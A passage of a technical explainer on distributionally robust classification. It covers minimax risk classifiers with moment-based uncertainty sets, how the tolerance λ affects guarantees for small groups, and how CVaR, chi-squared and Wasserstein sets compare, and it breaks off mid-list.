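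Barrainkua and colleagues first fix the scale of their Fourier features with λ0 = 0.3, then try ten values of λ0 between 0.01 and 1.0 and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. Their criteria are overall accuracy, the error on the worse-classified label, and combinations of the two. None of these measures coverage, and the largest value they try is far below 4.2. They say an advantage of the moment set is that it can contain p* with a tunable confidence, and therefore supports guarantees on group errors. This is true of the set in general, but the confidence is close to zero at the values they try.

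Mazuelas and colleagues defend small values of λ for learning because a λ that works with high probability for every possible distribution is likely to be much larger than the actual error in the averages for the one distribution and sample at hand. Their Theorem 7 bounds how far the learned classifier's error rate can exceed R_Φ, the lowest worst-case risk that any classifier could achieve if the true feature averages were known exactly. The bound is the sum of two terms, one proportional to the actual errors in the averages and the other to λ. The second term can be as large as λᵀ|μ∞|, where μ∞ is the vector of dual variables when the averages are known exactly. A λ far above the actual errors can therefore loosen the bound without any benefit to the classifier. The paper compares this with online learning, where systems learn from a stream of examples and step sizes with valid guarantees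 routinely do worse than more aggressive ones.

Developers who want both a good classifier and a valid guarantee can use two vectors, a small λ for learning and a large λ_δ, with coverage 1 − δ, for the guarantee. The dual formula gives a valid upper bound for every μ, so they can keep the prices μ* from the learning stage and replace λ with λ_δ. Only the term λᵀ|μ*| changes, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

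true error ≤ worst-case risk at λ + (λ_δ − λ)ᵀ|μ*|.

In the example with cases A, B and C, the worst-case risk at λ = 0.1 is 0.4 and the minimising μ is −1. With λ_δ = 0.5, the corrected bound is 0.4 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.8. Minimising over μ again with λ_δ can only tighten this bound. At λ_δ = 0.9, the corrected bound is 1.2, which is useless, and minimising again gives 1.

To test the choice of λ, Mazuelas and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples from the Adult and Pulsar datasets 50 times and treated the averages over each whole dataset as the true ones. This let them also set λ to a multiple of the actual error in each average, which is impossible in practice. The practical rule gave similar error rates. The error rate depended little on λ0, and for most values of λ0 the worst-case risk was close to the error rate, even when the set did not contain the true distribution. Setting λ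 equal to the actual errors gave the smallest valid bound, while smaller values gave lower error rates. The 95% guarantees they calculated from confidence intervals proposed by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas in 2020 were still informative.

On ten smaller datasets, with λ0 = 0.3, the worst-case risk was typically within about 0.05 of the error rate, or within about 0.1 when the classifier always picked its most probable label. All these tests used the overall error rate, so they give no reason to think that λ0 = 0.3 is large enough to protect a small group.

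Keeping λ0 fixed also loses a theoretical guarantee. Mazuelas and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that, with rich enough features, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the data grow. Their proof requires λ to shrink to zero more slowly than √(log n / n). With a fixed λ0, λ shrinks like 1/√n, which is too fast, so the theorem does not apply to the practical rule.

### How worst-case risk grows with λ

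In the dual formula, λ appears only in the term λᵀ|μ|, so for any fixed μ the expression to minimise is linear in each λᵢ, with slope |μᵢ|. The worst-case risk at a given λ is the minimum of these lines over μ. None of the lines slopes downwards, so the worst-case risk never falls as λ grows. It is also concave, meaning its slope never increases, because the minimum switches only to less steep lines as λᵢ grows.

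Where the best μ is unique, the worst-case risk rises at rate |μᵢ| as the tolerance λᵢ on feature i increases. If μᵢ is zero, a slightly wider tolerance on that feature does not change the worst-case risk. When λ is λ0 times the standard errors, the worst-case risk rises with λ0 at a rate equal to the sum of the |μᵢ|, each multiplied by the standard error of its feature.

The same conclusions follow from the distributions themselves. Every distribution allowed at a smaller λ is also allowed at a larger one, so the worst-case risk cannot fall as λ grows. It is also concave in λ. If we mix a worst-case distribution at λ = 0.1 with one at λ = 0.5 in equal parts, the mixture's feature averages are within 0.3 of τ and its risk is the mean of the two risks, so the worst-case risk at 0.3 is at least that mean. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie,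 2026) uses the same mixing argument for a different set, in which the adversary changes the observed inputs subject to a limit on the mean square of the changes.

For the A, B and C example, the risks across the set are as follows.

| λ | Lowest risk in the set | Highest risk in the set | A worst-case distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.7 on A, 0.3 on B |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B |
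| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 on A, 0.6 on B |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | all on B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | all on B |

The highest risk is 0.3 + λ for λ up to 0.7, and its slope of 1 matches the dual variable of −1. At λ = 0.7 the adversary can put all the probability on B, which the classifier always gets wrong. The risk cannot rise further, so the dual variable is zero for larger λ.

At λ = 0 the worst-case risk is 0.3, twice the average loss of 0.15 in the data. The 5% of cases at C contribute 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the average feature. The adversary can replace them with 20% of cases at B, which contribute the same 0.2 but add four times as much loss. Barrainkua and colleagues correctly note that the set shrinks and the worst-case risk becomes less conservative as λ decreases. But even at λ = 0 the method is not average-loss training, because many distributions can share the same feature averages.

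If the features in the example were instead an indicator for B and an indicator for C, the averages would fix the share of every kind of case. At λ = 0, the set would contain only the distribution of the data, with a risk of 0.15. A tolerance of 0.1 on each indicator would allow up to 20% of cases at B and 15% at C, which would raise the worst-case risk to 0.35. The gap between worst-case risk and average loss therefore comes partly from the tolerance λ, which developers can reduce by collecting more data, and partly from what the feature averages don't determine about the distribution, which remains as long as the features stay the same.

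### How far a group's share can move

Suppose one feature is a group indicator, equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Its average is the group's share of the population, s, and its variance is s(1 − s). For a group that makes up 10% of 1,000 training examples, the standard error of that average is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The table gives the range of shares in the moment set for this group and for a 1% group.

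| λ0 | Group with 10% of the data | Group with 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7% to 10.3% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% to 10.9% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 5 | 5.3% to 14.7% | 0% to 2.6% |

The smaller group's share can grow by a larger factor. At λ0 = 5, it can rise to more than 2.5 times its value in the data, while the 10% group's share can rise to about 1.5 times its value.

These ranges affect the choice between rules A and B. Rule A errs on 5% of the large group and 40% of the small one, and rule B errs on 6% and 32%. If only the small group's share changes, rule B has the lower risk once that share exceeds one ninth of the population, about 11.1%. At λ0 = 0.3 the share stops at 10.3%, so rule A has the lower worst-case risk as well as the lower average loss. Rule B has the lower worst-case risk when λ0 is above about 1.2, which is outside the range that Barrainkua and colleagues search.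 With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and λ0 must be above about 3.7 for rule B to have the lower worst-case risk. If developers keep λ0 fixed as their data grow, the small group's share can move less and less, even though the classifier may treat the group as badly as before.

The usual mapping turns a group indicator in Ψ(x) into two features, one for group members with each label. The group's share is the sum of the two features' averages. If the 10% group is evenly divided between the labels, each average has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. The two tolerances add up, so the share can range from 9.6% to 10.4% at λ0 = 0.3 and from 3.1% to 16.9% at λ0 = 5.

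The same reasoning covers any group whose indicator is a linear combination aᵀΦ of the features. Under a distribution p in the set, the group's share differs from its share in the data by aᵀ(E_p Φ − τ). Each component of E_p Φ − τ is at most λᵢ in size, so

|change in the group's share| ≤ λᵀ|a|.

The bound depends only on the absolute values of the entries of a, so a group's share can move further when developers can only describe the group by subtracting features. Leaving labels aside, suppose that 60% of borrowers earn at least 20 thousand and 50% earn at least 40 thousand, and that the features are indicators for these two thresholds. The 10% in between are the difference of the two, so a = (1, −1). The standard errors are 1.55 and 1.58 points, so at λ0 = 1 this group's share can move by up to 3.1 points in either direction. If the group had its own indicator, its share could move by only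 0.95 points. These are upper limits, because constraints on other features can restrict the share further.

Barrainkua and colleagues leave group membership out of the features, so a combination of features can equal the group indicator exactly only if the other columns determine who belongs to the group. If some combination aᵀΦ is always within ε of the indicator, the group's share can change by at most λᵀ|a| + 2ε. An error of ε = 0.05 therefore adds 10 percentage points to the bound, far more than the tolerance in the table at λ0 = 0.3.

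If there isn't even an approximate combination, λ has little control over the group's share. Replacing the loss with the group indicator in the dual formula gives the largest possible share. In the three-case example, a group made up of the cases at B would be 10% of the data, but its share could be anything from 0 to 30% at λ = 0, and up to 40% at λ = 0.1. A group made up of the cases at C would be 5% of the data and could reach only 7.5% at λ = 0 and 10% at λ = 0.1, because each case at C adds four times as much to the feature's average as a case at B.

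Even when a group's share of the population is fixed, the adversary can change who is in the group. If a group is 10% of the population and its average on some feature rises by 1, the population average rises by only 0.1, and the adversary can cancel that rise by lowering everyone else's average by 1/9. A constraint on the population average therefore restricts a small group much less than a large one.

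Barrainkua and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest error rates each group could have over the set, using training examples whose group they knew from their artificial population with a 10% minority. The range widened for both groups as λ0 increased and was always wider for the minority. At λ0 = 5, the distribution with the highest minority error reduced the weight of nearly every minority example except one and slightly raised the weight of all the majority examples. They take the weight on the majority as a sign that outliers influence the bound less. But the minority's error rate is an average over minority examples only, so under this distribution it depends mostly on one example.

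## The classifier that the dual problem produces

The worst-case risks so far were for classifiers that developers had already chosen. Training adds a second minimisation, over the classifier itself. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020) did this for the 0-1 loss in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*. They allow any rule, randomised or deterministic, instead of restricting the choice to a family such as linear rules, so the features determine the form of the best rule.

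### The smallest offset that leaves valid probabilities

For the 0-1 loss and a fixed classifier h, the dual problem is

min over μ of { 1 − τᵀμ + max over (x, y) of [Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − h(y|x)] + λᵀ|μ| }

In the dual formula, only the maximum depends on the classifier h. Choosing h and choosing the dual variables μ are both minimisations, so their order does not matter. We can fix μ, find the best classifier for it, and then minimise over μ.

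Call Φ(x, y)ᵀμ the score of label y at instance x. The maximum is at most v if every label at every instance has a probability of at least its score minus v:

h(y|x) ≥ Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − v

Probabilities cannot be negative, and those at one instance must add up to 1. A classifier that satisfies the inequality therefore exists exactly when, at each instance, the positive values left after subtracting v from each score add up to at most 1. The smallest offset v that meets this condition is called φ(μ), and at that value the largest of these sums equals 1.

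The sum of the positive values at an instance equals the largest sum over any set C of labels, because the best set includes the positive values and leaves out the negative ones. The condition is therefore that, for every non-empty C, the scores in C add up to at most 1 + |C|v, where |C| is the number of labels in C. Solving for v gives

φ(μ) = max over x and C of (Σ_{y in C} Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − 1) / |C|

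and the learning problem becomes

min over μ of { 1 − τᵀμ + φ(μ) + λᵀ|μ| }

The dual problem's minimum is the worst-case risk of the classifier it produces, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case risk. The problem is convex, like the dual for a fixed classifier, whereas finding the linear rule with the fewest errors on the training data is NP-hard. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, attribute much of this difference to randomisation. Mixing two randomised rules gives another randomised rule, whose error rate is the corresponding weighted average of theirs. Rules that must give each instance a single label cannot be mixed in this way.

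Mazuelas and colleagues derive the same problem by letting the adversary choose first. This does not change the lowest worst-case risk, as in Grünwald and Dawid's result on entropy.

### Two borrowers worked by hand

Suppose the possible labels are repayment and default, and two borrowers, P and Q, have the following scores. The last three columns give the offset that each set of labels requires.

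| Borrower | Repayment score | Default score | Repayment alone | Default alone | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.25 |

The largest offset, φ, is −0.1. Subtracting φ from P's scores gives 0.8 for repayment and 0.2 for default, which add up to 1. For Q it gives 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7. Mazuelas and colleagues divide each result by the total, so Q's probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43. If no score at an instance exceeds φ, they give every label the same probability.

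Dividing by the total is a convention, because any classifier that gives Q a probability of at least 0.4 for repayment and at least 0.3 for default has the same worst-case risk. For example, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) are equally good by this criterion, although they favour opposite labels. The probabilities at P cannot be varied in this way without changing the worst-case risk.

The plane above the losses shows why. If P repays, the loss is 0.2 and the score is 0.7. If P defaults, the loss is 0.8 and the score is 0.1. Both sums are 0.9, the highest value of loss plus score, so P touches the plane with either label. Q's sums are 0.73 and 0.77, so Q does not touch it. If these scores come from the best μ, the worst-case distribution puts no probability on Q, and small changes in how the classifier treats Q do not affect the worst-case risk.

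Developers who want a single answer for each instance can choose the label with the highest score, which is repayment for both borrowers. This deterministic rule has at most twice the error rate of the randomised one. When it is wrong, some other label scored at least as high as the true one, so the randomised rule had a probability of at least one half of being wrong too. This holds for each instance, so a group's error rate cannot more than double either, but it can come close. If everybody like Q defaults, the randomised rule misclassifies 57% of them and the deterministic rule misclassifies all of them.

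The deterministic rule usually has a lower overall error rate than the randomised rule. On the ten smaller datasets that Mazuelas and colleagues used, its error rate was lower on nine and the same on the tenth. The largest difference was on the QSAR dataset, where the rates were 12% and 18%.

### An average over the data and a maximum over instances

The data enter the learning problem partly through τ, the average of Φ over the training data, so τᵀμ is the average score of the correct labels. Each example has weight 1/n in this average, so a group with 10% of the examples supplies 10% of the weight.

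Suppose the dual variables μ give one label a score of 1 and the others a score of 0 at every instance. Then φ = 0, the classifier always chooses the label with score 1, and 1 − τᵀμ is its error rate on the training data. If the features can express rules A and B from the first section in this way, 1 − τᵀμ is 8.5% for rule A and 8.6% for rule B. Average-loss training also ranks A ahead of B, and only the term λᵀ|μ| could reverse that order in the dual objective.

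The offset φ does not depend on frequency, so P could be one borrower in 100,000 and still set the offset for everyone. Without P, φ would be −0.25, and the value of the learning problem at these values of the dual variables would be lower by 0.15, apart from P's tiny contribution to the averages. φ does not depend on the training labels either. It uses P's scores for both labels, so it would be the same whether P repaid or defaulted.

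One step of the subgradient method, a standard way to minimise such a function, shows how much influence P has. Apart from the penalty term, the step adds a multiple of τ to the dual variables and subtracts the same multiple of P's features, averaged over the two labels. P's features therefore have the same weight in this step as the average over the whole dataset. With the usual block mapping, the subtraction lowers P's two scores equally. The difference between them, which determines P's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, changes only through τ, where P counts as one example among n.

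A rare instance can therefore limit the scores of everybody with similar features, but its correct label gets only its proportional weight in the average. The scores of an instance that doesn't set φ can rise somewhat without changing φ. Raising Q's repayment score from 0.3 to 0.6 would leave φ at −0.1, because Q has 0.3 of unused probability. If Q repaid, the change would raise the average score of the correct labels. This would improve the training objective as long as the new dual variables did not raise the scores at P.

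Extreme feature values can give one instance a lot of influence, because the 0-1 loss limits an instance's loss to 1 but does not limit its score. Suppose the bank scored repayment as income in thousands divided by 100, and default as 0. A single borrower with an income of 200 thousand would have a repayment score of 2 and set the offset φ to 1. A borrower with an income of 50 thousand would score 0.5, which is below the offset, so the classifier would toss a coin. The learning problem would have a value of at least 1 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.6, so training rejects this scoring.

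The sine and cosine features used by Mazuelas and colleagues and by Barrainkua and colleagues avoid this problem. The squares of the sine and cosine of the same number add up to 1, so every instance has a feature vector of the same length. An instance can still have unusual features, but not unusually large ones.

### How the penalty switches features off

The term λᵀ|μ| is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the absolute size of each parameter and tends to set many parameters to exactly zero. The weight λᵢ varies by feature. It is large when the feature's average is uncertain, so that feature's parameter is penalized heavily.

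The bank's first four features show the effect when the repayment indicator has a coefficient of 1 and the other three have coefficients of 0. Every borrower then has a repayment score of 1 and a default score of 0, so φ = 0 and the classifier predicts that everyone will repay. With λ = (0.02, 1, 0.02, 1), the learning problem has the value 1 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.22.

No other multipliers give a lower value, because the earlier argument for λ = 0 still applies. The 22% of borrowers who default and another 22% who repay can all have an income of 30 thousand, while the remaining 56% repay and earn about 59.6 thousand. The multipliers on the two income features are therefore zero in this solution.

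*Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* turns this into a test for each feature. The method first finds a worst-case distribution using only some of the features. If the average of an unused feature under that distribution lies within its limits, adding the feature would not change the solution, and its dual variable can stay at zero. Wider limits are more likely to contain the average, so a larger λ usually leaves fewer features in use.

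Features that describe a small group are the first at risk of being dropped from the classifier. Suppose a feature equals 1 for k of the n training examples, all with the same label, and 0 for the rest. Its average is k/n, and for a small group its standard error is close to √k/n. Raising this feature's coefficient from 0 to 1 increases τᵀμ by k/n and adds λ0 × √k/n to the penalty. It cannot lower φ, because it never lowers a score. If k is less than about λ0², the penalty exceeds the gain, so no positive coefficient improves the objective. At λ0 = 5, this rules out positive coefficients for features with fewer than about 25 examples. At λ0 = 0.3, a single example is enough to avoid this particular limit.

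The same condition let the share of the 1% group, which had ten examples, fall to zero at λ0 = 5. Raising λ0 widens the range of populations the classifier must handle, but it can also remove the features that would let the classifier treat a small group differently.

Mazuelas and colleagues point out that the weights of an L1 penalty usually come from cross-validation, which requires training and testing on different parts of the data for each candidate value. In the dual problem, the weights can instead come directly from the lengths of the confidence intervals. But Barrainkua and colleagues choose λ0 on validation data, so their penalty works much like an ordinary L1 penalty.

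If λ is large enough, every dual variable is zero, so all scores are zero. With K possible labels, φ is then −1/K, which comes from the set C that contains every label. The classifier gives each label probability 1/K, and its worst-case risk is 1 − 1/K. For the bank, this happens once the uncertainty set contains a population in which half of the borrowers default and income is unrelated to default. With an average income of 46 thousand in both halves, this requires a tolerance of 0.3 on the two shares and 17 on the two income averages.

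### Fixing the distribution of instances

The earlier 0-1 methods that keep the observed instances in place, each with probability 1/n, let the adversary change only the labels. Theorem 3 of Mazuelas and colleagues gives the learning problem for this smaller set. Each instance x now has its own offset φ(μ, x), which is the largest value over label sets C at that instance alone, and the problem contains the average of these offsets:

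min over μ of { 1 − τᵀμ + (1/n) × [φ(μ, x₁) + … + φ(μ, xₙ)] + λᵀ|μ| }

With the same scores as before, P's offset is still −0.1, but Q's is now −0.25. Q's probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. If P is one borrower in 100,000, P's offset has a weight of 1/100,000.

Since τᵀμ is also an average over the training examples, the two terms combine into one loss for each example. With two labels, let d be the score of the true label minus the score of the other. The loss is

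max{0, (1 − d)/2, −d}

If P repaid, d is 0.6 and the loss is 0.2. If P defaulted, d is −0.6 and the loss is 0.8. For any d between −1 and 1, the loss equals the randomised rule's probability of error, which is its expected 0-1 loss. Below −1 the loss keeps growing, and an example with d = −3 has a loss of 3. The method is therefore average-loss training with a surrogate loss and an L1 penalty, and a minority group affects every term except the penalty in proportion to its share of the data.

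Farnia and Tse call this loss the minimax hinge loss, after the hinge loss max(0, 1 − d) used by support vector machines. Fathony, Asif and colleagues call it the adversarial zero-one loss in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018), where they study it for any number of labels. They prove that it is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and rich enough features it leads to the classifier with the lowest possible error rate. Two well-known extensions of the hinge loss to more than two labels lack this property, and a third that has it often does badly when there are few features.

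Farnia and Tse also show that when the uncertainty set fixes how often each instance occurs, the log-loss leads to ordinary logistic regression and the squared error leads to least-squares linear regression. Logistic regression already minimises a worst-case loss over a set of distributions described by averages. Using a worst case over such a set therefore does not show that a method treats minorities differently from average-loss training. The difference comes from letting the adversary change how often each instance occurs.

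That freedom requires more computation, because fixing the instances makes learning simpler, as Mazuelas and colleagues note in their work on generalised entropies.

### Solving the problem with many examples and labels

Most large models are trained by stochastic gradient methods, which update the parameters using a small random batch of examples. This works because the average loss in a batch estimates the average loss in the whole dataset. The maximum in a batch does not estimate the maximum in the dataset in the same way. For example, a batch without P would give φ = −0.25 instead of −0.1. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* gives this as the reason stochastic methods don't suit the moment set.

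In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) again fix the distribution of instances, so that they can train deep networks with stochastic gradients. Their family of losses runs from the 0-1 loss of a randomised rule to the log-loss, and the offset again makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the 0-1 end, the adversary's worst-case choice is to split the probability equally among all labels to which the classifier gives nonzero probability, so P's labels would be evenly split even though the classifier gives repayment a probability of 0.8. At the log-loss end, the worst-case label probabilities equal the classifier's own.

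For the moment set, the learning problem can be written as a linear program with one constraint for each combination of an instance and a non-empty set of labels. With 100 labels, there are about 10³⁰ such sets for every instance. Sorting the labels by score avoids checking them all, because among sets of the same size, the one with the highest-scoring labels requires the highest offset. Suppose three labels have scores of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.5. The first label alone requires an offset of −0.3, the first two require 0.05, and all three require −0.13. The algorithm adds labels from the highest score to the lowest and keeps the set with the highest offset, which here is the first two.

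The large-scale method first solves the problem with only a few constraints and features. It then adds the constraints that the solution violates most and the features whose averages lie furthest outside their limits, solves the problem again, and repeats. This is efficient because only a few instances usually determine φ at the solution. The rest of the training data affect the classifier only through τ and λ.

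On Pulsar, the method took about 7 seconds, compared with 70 for the full linear program and 250 for a subgradient method. On MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, it took about 42 minutes, compared with 50 hours for the subgradient method. On CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 images and 100 labels, it took 27 hours, and neither of the other two methods produced a solution.

All these computations take the maximum over a sample of instances, such as the training data. Theorem 9 of Mazuelas and colleagues gives an upper bound on how much this can weaken the guarantee on the error rate, but the bound is very loose. With two labels and 2,000 feature averages, it falls below 10 percentage points only when the sample has about 2.8 billion instances. Far fewer were enough in the earlier tests on Adult and Pulsar.

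The proof is less reassuring for a small group. It shows that the offset found from the sample also works for most of the population, and it counts the remaining instances as possible errors. A group that makes up 1% of the population could lie entirely among those remaining instances, and the overall guarantee would change by only one percentage point.

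## What tail performance means

Researchers often describe robust training as a way to improve tail performance, meaning performance on the cases with the highest losses. Duchi and Namkoong gave this description a mathematical basis for reweighting sets that limit how far a distribution can diverge from the data. For these sets, the worst-case risk depends only on losses above a threshold. If the set is large enough, this risk also bounds the average loss of every group above a chosen size, even when group membership is unknown. Neither result carries over to the moment set, and both become much weaker when each prediction counts only as right or wrong.

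### Only losses above a threshold count

In a reweighting set, the adversary multiplies the probability of each labelled case by a non-negative weight w. The weights must average 1 over the data so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. A divergence measures how far the weights are from 1. The chi-squared divergence, for example, is the average of (w − 1)². If a tenth of the cases get twice their usual weight and the rest get 8/9 of theirs, the divergence is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11. The uncertainty set contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most a chosen radius r.

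To derive the dual formula, take any permitted weights and any number η. Since the weights average 1,

E[wL] = η + E[w(L − η)]

Let (L − η)₊ be the excess of the loss over η, which is L − η for losses above η and zero for the rest. Replacing L − η with the excess turns negative terms into zeros, so the right-hand side cannot fall. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E[w(L − η)₊] ≤ √E[w²] × √E[(L − η)₊²]

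The average of w² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is at most 1 + r. For every η, therefore,

worst-case risk ≤ η + √(1 + r) × √E[(L − η)₊²]

Duchi and Namkoong prove that the best choice of η makes the two sides equal. Unless r is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the highest loss, each case's worst-case weight is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds η, and cases with losses below η get no weight.

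The table shows the worst-case weights for a small example with an average loss of 0.6.

| Loss | Share of the data | Weight when r = 1 | Weight when r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.47 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.83 | 6.80 |
| Worst-case risk | | 1.45 | 2.29 |

When r = 4, the best threshold is 0.31, and the worst-case distribution gives no weight to the half of the data with a loss of 0.1. When r = 1, the best threshold is −0.25, which is below every loss, so every data point keeps some weight. The worst-case risk is then the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses. In this example, the threshold rises above the lowest loss only when r exceeds 2.88. A small divergence set therefore penalises variation in the losses across the whole dataset and doesn't single out a tail.

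Duchi and Namkoong also allow divergences based on the average of wᵏ for other values of k above 1. The excess is then raised to the power k/(k − 1), so it is squared when k = 2 and cubed when k = 1.5. At the same radius, a smaller k makes the uncertainty set larger and puts more emphasis on the highest losses.

### The mean loss of the worst fraction

Another way to restrict the adversary is to cap every weight at 1/α, where α is a fraction such as 0.2. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the fraction α of the data with the highest losses and zero weight to the rest. The worst-case risk is the mean loss over that fraction, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the worst fifth of the data consists of the cases with losses of 1 and 3, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.

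The dual formula again has a threshold, but the excess is no longer squared:

CVaR at α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(L − η)₊] }

In the example, η = 1 gives 1 + 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 2. Duchi and Namkoong treat CVaR as the limit of their family as k goes to infinity. They also note that the worst-case risk over any of their divergence sets is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of α, although it is hard to determine exactly which group sizes a given radius protects.

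### A guarantee for groups of unknown members

The cap on the weights limits the average loss of any group that makes up a share s ≥ α of the population. A case with probability p within the group has probability at least s × p in the population, since people outside the group can only add to it. The group's distribution is therefore a reweighting of the population with weights of at most 1/s, which is no more than 1/α. This puts it in the uncertainty set, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR at α.

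This proof uses only the group's share of the population, so it covers groups defined by age or ethnicity, overlapping groups, and arbitrary collections of people. In the example, every group with at least 20% of the population has an average loss of at most 2.

Only a group made up of exactly the worst fifth would reach that limit. If the high losses were spread evenly over all groups, each group's average loss would be 0.6. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this kind of bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses. In that case, training on the bound improves results for a group that was already doing well on average.

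Developers still need a value for α. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating it with a survey method that protects privacy. Each person is asked whether they belong to the group and flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. The expected share of people who answer yes is β = 1/4 + α/2, so α = 2β − 1/2. If 30% of people answer yes, the group's estimated share is 10%, and no single answer reveals whether that person belongs to it.

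Hashimoto and colleagues say their version of the guarantee is unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, because the worst-case "minority" may differ from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. They also warn that outliers with high losses can easily resemble a minority group.

### The radius for a chi-squared guarantee

Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-squared set with radius (1/α − 1)². Their proof relies on the same cap of 1/α on the weights w in a group's distribution. They bound |w − 1| by 1/α − 1 everywhere, then square the bound.

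The cap also gives a smaller radius. Since w is at most 1/α, w² is at most w/α. The weights average 1, so w² averages at most 1/α, and the divergence is at most 1/α − 1. No smaller radius works for every group of share α, because a group with no cases in common with the rest of the population has exactly this divergence.

| Smallest group share α | 1/α − 1 | (1/α − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
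| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

With α = 0.2 in the example, a radius of 4 gives a bound of 2.29, while a radius of 16 gives 3, the highest loss in the data. Li and colleagues prove that the CVaR at α always lies between the worst group's risk and the chi-squared bound of Hashimoto and colleagues, so CVaR gives the tighter guarantee when α is known.

The radius (1/α − 1)² is too small for groups larger than half the population. In the group's distribution, a case outside the group has a weight of 0, which differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1. If a 60% group has a loss of 1 and everybody else has a loss of 0, the radius is 0.44 and the worst-case risk is 0.93, less than the group's actual loss. This error doesn't matter when developers set the radius from the smallest of several groups, because that group has at most half the population and its radius is large enough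 for the others too.

The paper's dual formula also has an extra factor of 2 on the radius. This factor fits Duchi and Namkoong's definition of the divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)², but not the paper's own definition. The bound is still valid with the extra factor, but looser.

### What different uncertainty sets protect

A third common type of set uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The three types of set protect against different changes.

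| Uncertainty set | What the adversary can change | What the dual formula computes | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence or CVaR set | The weights of cases in the data | An average of the excess over one threshold | Groups above a chosen share, if the radius is large enough |
| Moment set | All the cases and their probabilities, within limits on m averages | One maximum of loss plus price over all possible cases | Populations with similar feature averages, including unobserved cases |
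| Wasserstein set | The positions of the cases | An average, over the data, of the worst version near each case | Populations in which cases have moved a short distance |

In the CVaR formula, a loss can exceed the threshold, and each excess adds to the bound in proportion to how often it occurs. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 examples, each example in the tail has a weight of 0.005. In the moment dual, a rare case can raise the bound as much as a common one. The CVaR threshold is the same for every case, while the height of the plane in the moment dual depends on the case's features.

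The moment set gives no direct guarantee for a group whose feature averages differ from the overall averages by more than λ, because that group's distribution is outside the set. In the bank example, the set allowed the share of repayers to differ from 80% by at most 2 percentage points. The distribution of a group in which 70% repay is therefore outside the set, and the group's error rate can be higher than the worst-case risk.

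Kuhn and colleagues show in their survey that the chi-squared divergence is the largest value, over all bounded functions of a case, of the squared change in the function's average divided by the function's variance. A chi-squared set with radius λ0²/n therefore contains exactly the reweightings under which no such function's average moves by more than λ0 standard errors. The moment set applies the same limit only to the m chosen features, so it contains this chi-squared set and usually many other distributions.

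With λ0 = 0.3 and 1,000 examples, this radius is 0.00009. The guarantee for a group with 10% of the population needs a radius of 9, which is 100,000 times larger. For divergence sets, Duchi and Namkoong distinguish a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which gives confidence bounds on the ordinary risk, from a fixed radius, which protects against real changes in the population. The usual choice of λ gives a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

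For the Wasserstein set, the survey's dual formula has a single price κ for each unit of distance:

min over κ ≥ 0 of { κr + average over the data of max over z of [L(z) − κ × distance from the data point to z] }

Suppose a tenth of the bank's borrowers are defaulters with an income of 39 thousand. The threshold rule classifies them correctly, but the adversary can move them all to 40 thousand, which adds 10 points to the error rate while changing incomes by an average of only 0.1 thousand per borrower in the data. The set is useful against small measurement errors. Raising a group's share from 10% to 20% takes a much larger change, an average of 2 thousand per borrower, if the group's incomes differ from everyone else's by 20 thousand. Duchi and Namkoong add that Wasserstein problems have practical solutions only in restricted cases, and that divergence sets are easier to compute with.

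### The collapse with the 0-1 loss

Divergence sets do little to help minority groups when a deterministic classifier is scored with the 0-1 loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case risk then depends only on the overall error rate.

Suppose the adversary gives different weights to different errors. Replacing these weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged, because every error has a loss of 1. It can't increase the divergence either, because the function that defines a divergence is convex. The same argument applies to the correct predictions. The adversary therefore needs only one weight for all errors and another for all correct predictions, and the best pair depends on nothing but the error rate e. For the two sets discussed above, the worst-case risks are

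- CVaR at α: e/α, or 1 if that is smaller
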